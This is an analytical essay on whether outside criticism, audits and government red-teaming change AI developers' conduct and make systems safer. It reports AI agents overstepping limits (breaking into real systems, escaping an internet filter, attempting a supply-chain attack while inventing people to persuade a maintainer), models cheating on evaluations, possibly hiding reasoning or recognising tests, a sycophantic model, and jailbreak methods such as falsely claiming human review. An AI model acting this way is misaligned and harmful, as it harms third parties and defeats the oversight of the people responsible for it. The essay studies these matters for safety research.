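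Campaigners seem to have most influence when an official is about to decide something the company needs. In May 2025, with the restructuring still awaiting review, OpenAI gave up a central part of its plan within a month of the coalition's petition. OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk's lawsuit and from the attorneys general, who had doubts of their own. The campaigners' requests a year later were more modest, but OpenAI had already completed the restructuring. Bonta may have had his own reasons to act firmly after the attack. He had cleared the restructuring based on OpenAI's safety and security commitments, and as an elected official he would have to answer critics if his agreement with the company looked weak.

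Campaign groups can also sue, but they have less legal power than a state. A private group usually has to show that a company's conduct has injured it, whereas an attorney general can sue on behalf of the public. Days before California acted, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav. They are asking for far more than California is.

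Persuasion without legal power worked best on smaller matters, such as getting a company to fix a flaw before a researcher published it. It can do little once a company has committed itself, as when Achiam objected after OpenAI had already served the subpoenas. But even California's legal powers may not reveal much. Myrow, who covers lawsuits against Silicon Valley companies, notes that these lawsuits can reveal what happened behind the scenes only if the parties don't settle before trial.

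## Whether published criticism changes what companies do

Most critics of AI companies can't sue them or demand their records. They can only publish what they find and hope the company responds. To show that a criticism influenced a company, one would want a dated criticism, a later change that matches it, and some reason to think the change wouldn't have happened anyway. That reason is usually the hardest to find, because AI companies update their products every few months, and a version that is better in some respect will follow almost any complaint.

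The evidence that criticism changed a company's behavior is stronger when the company had announced a different plan beforehand, or when rivals that were not criticized did not change. The oldest good study of the question compared criticized companies with rivals that had escaped criticism.

### Naming the makers of face-analysis software

In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In December 2017 the researchers sent the companies a version of their paper that left out the companies' names, and in February 2018 they published the full study, "Gender Shades".

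Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions by then, IBM about two months after it received the paper and the others after about six. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, which were already low, had hardly changed. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered.

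The table gives the difference in error rate between the group that each product classified worst and the group it classified best.

| Company | Named in "Gender Shades" | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

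There is good evidence that the criticism influenced the companies it named. Their largest improvements were for the group that "Gender Shades" had found they were failing, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the paper when they announced their updates.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker because the researchers measured those two products only once, so nobody knows how accurate they were in May 2017. Amazon's software might have been improving quickly from a very bad start, or it might not have changed at all. Kairos had also publicly responded to "Gender Shades", so the criticism of its rivals may have affected it too.

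After *Actionable Auditing* named Amazon, the company faced the same public criticism and also updated its product. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest accuracy gaps between groups on guessing gender, the task researchers had publicly tested them on. This suggests that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors measure. Those fixes would still have helped people whose gender the software got wrong, but police mostly use such software for a different task, identifying people.

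A company can also choose a measure that makes its improvement look larger. After updating its software, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found about 17%. IBM had counted only answers the software gave with more than 99% confidence.

The companies made much bigger changes in June 2020, during mass protests against racism in American policing. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The studies had given campaigners, shareholders and legislators evidence to cite, but had not led to changes this large in the more than two years before the protests.

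### Ranking companies on transparency

A Stanford-led team tried to put similar pressure on the makers of foundation models, large general-purpose models that other products can build on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from. The team said it wanted to get companies to share more, as well as measure how much they shared.

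| Edition | Developers scored | Average score out of 100 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition, in which the researchers collected public information themselves |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but developers submitted reports about their own practices |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | New indicators, including some on data collection and monitoring, and several new companies |

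*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other pressures, drives improvement. The 21-point rise in 2024 appears to support this, but part of it must come from the new method. The researchers asked 19 developers for reports, and the five that didn't agree would probably have scored worse than the 14 that did. A developer writing its own report can also point to information that an outside researcher would have missed.

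But the reports also included facts that the developers had never published. The developers disclosed these facts because someone sent them a list of questions and was going to publish a score. Few would have volunteered them then, so this is decent evidence that letting companies reply made them disclose more.

The earlier rise in scores doesn't show that the companies had become more open in general. When the researchers changed the questions in 2025, the average fell by 18 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) treats the fall as a real deterioration. The averages alone can't prove that, since the new questions may have been harder and the newcomers included DeepSeek and xAI, which disclose little. Still, companies that had become more open in general would have had ready answers to some of the new questions. The fall is roughly what we would expect if companies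 disclosed what the index scored and not much else.

The 2025 edition also found five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of the largest developers, in the middle of the ranking. It attributes this to big companies wanting to avoid an embarrassingly low place but having little reason to be highly transparent. If so, a ranking can push a company away from the bottom but has much less influence after that.

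Some companies don't seem to mind ranking near the bottom. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight also graded in the previous edition, only Meta improved, from a D to a D+. Three kept the same grade and four got lower ones.

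The institute did persuade companies to answer questions. Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the previous edition, and called this a win for transparency. In the July results, all nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for "existential safety", which concerns their readiness to control AI that could threaten humanity. Anthropic got a B+ for the first and a D+ for the second. The institute campaigns on this risk, and its panel may grade that category more strictly, but answering a survey is also much easier than working out how to control superhuman AI.

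### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence of influence than the rankings, because METR records what it objected to and what Anthropic then changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received a draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August and published its review on 28 October.

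An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Some of the remaining issues were new, so METR and Anthropic must have settled more than 11 of the original ones, some through revisions to the report and others through explanations.

In one exchange, questions from METR led Anthropic to discover its own mistake. Training that penalises a model for writing suspicious reasoning may teach it to hide that reasoning from the people who monitor it instead of changing its behaviour. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that this had not happened. Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

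Anthropic probably would not have made this correction without METR, since it had just told METR the opposite. METR also originally recommended that the company avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind. METR was encouraged that Anthropic had suggested steps in this direction for future models, but couldn't yet tell whether the company would follow through.

Other objections remained. METR thought Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test without writing anything down, in which case good behaviour during the test would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

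Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on 11 February 2026, received METR's draft review two weeks later, and sent back a revised report on 3 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's main argument assumed dangerous goals would come mostly from reinforcement learning, when earlier stages of training might also produce them.

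But METR said the model might recognise Anthropic's tests. It had made the same complaint about Opus 4 in October, and it still found the evidence unsatisfactory. A company can revise an argument in a few days, but it may need months of research to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

METR also objected to how Anthropic had used a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so, but three had at first called it likely and two had said it was already possible. All five withdrew those answers after the company asked what they had meant.

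METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examined the survey more closely because Anthropic had based much of its case on it. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%, so an answer from someone who thought there was a 45% chance would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low. METR also learned that one of the five who had been contacted never directly answered the question, though Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

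METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. Rewriting the report could not fix the survey's other faults, and METR kept its objections to them in its updated review. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based that view largely on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

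Customers were already using all of the models, so these reviews could not have delayed their release. Anthropic also had the power to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, but it let METR publish one without redactions and the other with a single point reworded. This suggests that it was willing to accept public criticism of its reasoning, but it never had to decide how to respond to a finding that the risk was too high.

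### The speed of AI research at Anthropic

In the May review, METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of AI research. METR argued that AI might greatly speed up the research while people still chose its direction, and that this could be dangerous too.

Six months later METR reported that something like this was happening. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the report, for which METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report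 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

That is a more serious charge than designing a survey badly, because it means the published report gave readers the wrong impression about a risk that Anthropic considers important. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

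Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, answered the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details might show rivals how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, along with new safety and security measures.

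By the end of November Anthropic had postponed the start of training its next model, the most expensive change that anyone could plausibly connect to one of METR's reviews. METR's findings may have strengthened the case for a delay inside the company, since the timing fits and a delay is a natural response to a finding that research is moving too fast. But no public evidence shows that the findings were decisive. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still collecting data, and McCandlish's post shows that Anthropic was already preparing new measures when the review came out.

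Some changes are even harder to trace to critics. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. According to the report's changelog, Anthropic clarified several statements three days later. One correction made clear that testers had attacked only one key component of the company's monitoring system. A critic may well have pointed out the mistake, but the changelog doesn't mention one, and an Anthropic employee could have noticed it.

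### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and agreeing with whatever they said. Altman admitted on 27 April that the model had become too sycophantic, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an additional reward in training, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The update's standard test results looked fine, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong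 decision.

Users' complaints almost certainly caused OpenAI to withdraw the update. The company had just chosen to release it, reversed that decision within three days, and its chief executive publicly acknowledged the problem while people were complaining about it. Testers had noticed the same problem earlier, but they had only their impressions to report and did not change the decision to launch, which its supporters backed with numbers.

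OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the test results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, build tests for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. These changes directly address the failure. But while outsiders could confirm that the old model was back, they have no way to check whether a tester's doubts have blocked a launch since then.

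The withdrawal was also easy. OpenAI still had the previous version, and an annoying chatbot could drive customers to a rival, the threat Hirschman called exit. A few months later, the same threat had the opposite effect. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Critics who worried about attachment to a flattering chatbot would have preferred it to stay retired. OpenAI seems to have responded to the number of unhappy customers, whether or not what they wanted made the product safer.

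### Google's missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model and how its developer tested it. In 2023 Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish safety information about significant new models. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) drew attention to the missing card on 3 April. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

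In mid-April Google published a model card of about six pages. Experts complained that it contained too little about dangerous capabilities, and Google added more within weeks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its commitments.

This case is useful because Google had said in advance when it would publish the card. Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available in June, so the card appeared about two months earlier than planned. Criticism is the obvious explanation, though Google may also have wanted the document ready for business customers, who were starting to use a preview version.

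Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came too late for anyone who wanted to judge the model before using it, but in November 2025 the company published a card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release. By then it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California had passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro may have contributed to this change, but Google would soon have had to publish such documents on time anyway.

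### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out increasing levels of danger and the safeguards each required. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the model. Other companies followed with similar policies, so Anthropic's became the best-known example of a company limiting itself before any law did.

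Anthropic had already loosened part of its safety policy by May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the 2023 version promised to define the fourth level of danger before Anthropic reached the third. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. Obsolete added these answers to its article, but Anthropic did not restore the promise.

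In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under version 3 of the policy, the company would no longer commit to stopping if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

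In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He approved of parts of it, including stronger security against insiders.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so openly. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Some people joined the company or defended it to sceptics because it had promised to stop even when stopping would hurt its business. If the promise held only while Anthropic was comfortably ahead, it covered few of the situations in which people would have wanted it to apply.

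Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. The institute lowered some grades in response, but there is no sign that this led any of the four to restore its commitment.

Version 3 did give critics more information. Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a plan for future safety work, and to work towards outside review of the reports. In effect, it replaced a rule about when it would stop with a commitment to explain more often why it was continuing. METR's 2026 reviews show that outsiders can do a lot with these explanations, but outsiders can't use them to make Anthropic stop.

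### What criticism has and hasn't obtained

Published criticism has most often changed what companies write. In response to it, companies have corrected risk reports, answered surveys, disclosed facts for an index and published a late model card. Criticism has also improved products when the fault was easy to measure or customers disliked it, as with the face-analysis software and GPT-4o. OpenAI's new launch process would go further than these changes if the company follows it.

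There is much less evidence that criticism alone has made a frontier developer keep an expensive promise, hold back a model it wanted to release, or give an outsider power over the release decision. OpenAI, for example, accepted conditions on its restructuring when two attorneys general could have held up the deal.

Companies sometimes accept large costs for safety. In autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, including the abandoned pause and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes Amodei's reply, which listed decisions that had cost the company something, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biological information aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these were expensive, but thought circumstances had partly forced some of them. The exchange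 doesn't show that critics persuaded Anthropic to make any of these decisions.

Calvin's list also contained a smaller example of the usual pattern, in which a company under criticism revises what it says about a risk. Anthropic had written to Congress about incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems, attributing them to a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back.

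This record probably understates critics' influence, because it leaves out warnings made in private and plans that managers dropped for fear of criticism. It also overrepresents changes that companies like to announce.

Even so, someone could test whether criticism affects the expensive decisions. A company would need to announce a model's release date, and an evaluator would then need to publish a clear objection before that date. If the company delayed the release, the criticism would be a likely cause, and if it went ahead, people would at least know that it had read the objection first. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports through May 2026 all came after the models were on sale, so none could provide that test.

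## Whether outside scrutiny makes AI systems safer

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Claude, which made the report more accurate but did not change the model. Scrutiny can improve a company's documents and policies without preventing accidents. A safety outcome is a change in how often accidents happen or how much harm they do, such as fewer or less damaging break-ins by AI agents.

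Repairing a flaw in an AI system closes off one way for things to go wrong, which a new policy may never do. But the repair might not reduce harm, because attackers might use a different flaw instead, or perhaps nobody would have used the first one. Most of the direct evidence on whether outside scrutiny makes AI safer concerns such repairs.

### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with the developers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of the institutes' findings.

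OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent had access to and impersonated the customer on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. It then got around them by hijacking the AI, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of CAISI's report. But CAISI had attacked a version already on sale, so customers had been exposed until the fix.

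AISI's work on biological misuse started earlier in the process. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, released in July and August. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some concerned settings that let harmful material through without triggering any check, and others led OpenAI to retrain parts of its monitoring.

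Government testers found that they could get a message past Anthropic's filters by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed it. They also developed a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different forbidden requests, by encoding the harmful parts of a conversation. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. A redesign is better evidence of lasting improvement than a patch, because it may stop attacks that nobody has tried yet.

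Almost all of these details come from the two companies, which had an interest in describing the work as a success. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the work took place but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same. But AISI and CAISI knew what they had found and publicly endorsed the companies' accounts, so it seems unlikely that the companies made up anything significant.

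### Whether the fixes held

A repair can fail, or create a new weakness, so it helps to know whether the testers attacked the system again afterwards.

| System | What testers found | What happened after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security weaknesses | OpenAI mentions no second test by CAISI |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | More than a dozen weaknesses | AISI tested again in several rounds and found attacks harder to develop |
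| Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Several kinds of jailbreak | Both institutes tested later versions, but Anthropic gives no result for each repair |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | A universal jailbreak for hacking requests | AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for hacking requests | AISI found new ones in every round |

AISI developed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the result, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. The safeguards may well have improved, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of them, even though anyone could use the model in ChatGPT.

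OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI often found universal jailbreaks within hours, and that some of them let the model carry out long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but was unusually frank in reporting that AISI expected to find more like them. Four private testing companies had also attacked the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

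The same document includes a re-test that OpenAI ran itself. The best attack found by OpenAI's automated search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This is an improvement against one attack, but AISI's continuing success suggests that the re-test shows little about how the safeguards handle attacks OpenAI hasn't seen.

Safeguards show signs of progress over a longer period. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known method. Defeating the newer system's safeguards took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and required a new method. AISI has still found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and it found much less progress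 outside biology and in models whose weights anyone can download.

AISI attributes the improvement partly to developers finding and fixing jailbreaks faster, and its own testing presumably helped them do that. But it also credits new monitoring and training methods, and says a system's safeguards depend mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. A company that works hard on safeguards probably also welcomes more testers, so the comparison can't show how much the testers contributed. The comparison also measures only how hard an attack is, and nobody knows how many real attacks the extra seven hours prevented.

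### What changed after the 2026 incidents

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some reinforcement learning for its newest models. Axios reported on 18 August that this pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes other measures, including stronger network isolation and using AI to look for ways into the company's own systems. AI also sorts almost all security alerts before a person sees them. The incident doesn't explain all of these measures, because some continued earlier work.

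On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had so far halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The order of events suggests that the incidents caused these first changes more than any outside report did. OpenAI announced its pause eight days before METR and Redwood's investigators published their findings. Anthropic listed its changes while it was still planning a review by METR. Any company whose agents had broken into someone else's systems would have strong reasons to stop and look for the cause.

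Outsiders may have influenced the details. The investigators were at OpenAI asking questions in August, the outside review of its monitoring ended that month, and the company may have acted in anticipation of both reports. The clearest case of outside influence concerns how other organisations test OpenAI's models. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review when testers may connect its models to the internet, how testers should monitor the models, and when they must stop. This was the day after AISI told it about an incident during AISI's own tests, and six days after Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reported a similar one. Both testers were reporting their own accidents, so even here it is hard to separate their influence from that of the incidents.

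Incidents continued after the reforms. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI paused training again. Later that month AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off during the test, so these figures are better evidence of what the model tends to do than of what customers would encounter.

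The August changes may still have helped. The models were becoming more capable, and without the changes there might have been more incidents, or worse ones. Checking this would require incident counts from before and after the changes, made in the same way, and neither company had published any.

### Accidents under scrutiny

OpenAI and Anthropic had these incidents even though both already worked with more outside evaluators than most of their rivals, which is awkward for supporters of outside evaluation. This may be because the evaluators were mostly examining something else. Government testers had spent much of their time on whether customers could misuse a finished product, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI. If so, the problem was that the evaluators' task left out an important source of danger, not that they failed at it.

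Heavily scrutinised companies could have more incidents than others even if scrutiny made their systems safer. The companies with the most capable models also attract the most evaluators, and only a capable model can break into a well-defended system. Heavily scrutinised companies may also find and report incidents that a less watched company would miss.

Outside testing can also cause accidents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

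AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Mistakes in some of the instructions made the exercise appear solvable only by going beyond it. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the agents live. A week before the alert, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. That was a reason to watch the agents more closely, even though cheating in an exercise is very different from deceiving a stranger. AISI admits that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough.

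In the simpler accident at Irregular, the company told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. The test's fictional target also happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used login details it found to operate the site. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models.

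AISI has since promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that the agents can solve each task in the intended way. The incidents were also informative, because AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. But the maintainer who refused the code had not agreed to take part in a test, and the accidents that outside testing causes count against its benefits.

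### Evidence from three other industries

The Gujarat experiment found that honest audits can reduce pollution where a regulator has power over the factories. Three studies from the United States give a better idea of what publicity can do and how it can go wrong.

In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers it had fined heavily, usually $40,000 or more. The economist Matthew Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), used that threshold as a natural experiment, since workplaces fined slightly above and slightly below it are probably much alike, but only those above it are likely to appear in a press release. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries there fell too. Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections.

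Inspectors had already established that the employer had broken a specific rule, and neighbouring employers knew that the same rule applied to them and that an inspector might come. Johnson's results also suggest that employers feared how their workers would react, since the effect was stronger where workers had more bargaining power. AI developers have few common rules that an outsider can catch them breaking, and no inspector visits them all. They probably do have reason to fear their workers' reaction, because AI researchers are hard to replace and many of them care about safety. So a published finding that one company had skipped a safety test might make its rivals more careful, especially if a law required the test.

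In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and three colleagues used records collected by two organisations to compare how quickly software companies fixed security flaws before and after the public learned of them. Disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Companies also responded faster to more serious flaws.

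Disclosure speeds up repairs because once a flaw is public, attackers can use it and customers will ask why it is still there. The company must also be able to write a repair that removes the flaw. It could do so for the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, but the GPT-5.6 tests suggest that most jailbreaks can't be removed this way. A developer also can't repair copies of a model whose weights it has published. The study measured how quickly flaws were repaired, not whether the repairs made anyone safer. Publishing a flaw before the repair is ready could help attackers more than customers.

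The third study is a warning. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations to help patients choose better hospitals and surgeons. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and three colleagues compared elderly patients in these states with those elsewhere, before and after the change. They included everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, so that surgeons couldn't improve the results by turning people away.

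After the two states began publishing report cards, their bypass patients were about 4% to 5% healthier before surgery than the trend elsewhere would have predicted, as measured by their earlier hospital costs. Hospitals did more bypasses, costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. The economists concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run, even though they helped match some patients with suitable hospitals.

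Surgeons could choose their patients, and they knew more about how ill each patient was than the published scores reflected. AI developers can similarly show evaluators a model that will do well and keep a riskier one for internal use. They can also make a model refuse more requests, which improves its safety scores but turns away some people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI says that its safeguards against hacking for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that this gets in the way of some legitimate users. It lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model and offers vetted security specialists wider access, but a hospital's only computer technician may not have time to apply while investigating an intrusion.

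### How scrutiny can make things worse

Developers can get better at passing tests without making their systems much safer. The makers of face-analysis software improved most on the task that researchers had measured. OpenAI gives AISI the exact wording of its policies and live information about how its filters score each message, and uses the attacks that AISI finds to improve those filters. This finds flaws quickly, but if the same testers come back with similar methods, the safeguards may become strongest against those testers. An evaluator could guard against this by keeping some attacks secret for the next round.

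Scrutiny can also discourage companies from documenting incidents. If an engineer records that an agent escaped, an evaluator may publish that record or a state may use it in court. A company worried about this might log fewer incidents or define them more narrowly, which would improve its record without making its systems safer. If outside review happens only when a company releases a model, the company also has a reason to keep the model for internal use. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use as well, which would remove part of that incentive.

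Outside scrutiny can also give false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The GPT-5.5 system that OpenAI deployed, for example, was already different from the one AISI had broken into. A hospital might therefore buy a product because of a favourable report on a version that no longer exists. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

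Outside testing takes up the time of engineers with scarce skills, who could otherwise be building safeguards. OpenAI's engineers met AISI about once a week during the 2025 work and built special versions of the system for AISI to attack. Anthropic and the institutes were in daily contact at critical times. This was probably time well spent while AISI was finding serious weaknesses, but it would be wasteful if ten evaluators each asked for a slightly different version and found the same flaw. Evaluators could save engineers time by sharing test versions and a list of known flaws.

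### A study that could settle the question

The best way to find out whether outside scrutiny makes AI safer would be to give evaluators access to projects at randomly assigned times and count accidents the same way throughout. Suppose five developers each divide their work with AI agents into eight projects. In the first quarter, no project has an embedded evaluator. From the second quarter on, two more projects at each company, drawn at random, get one each quarter, until all eight have one in the fifth. Projects still waiting would serve as a comparison for the rest. Every project would eventually get an evaluator, so companies couldn't exclude the worst ones.

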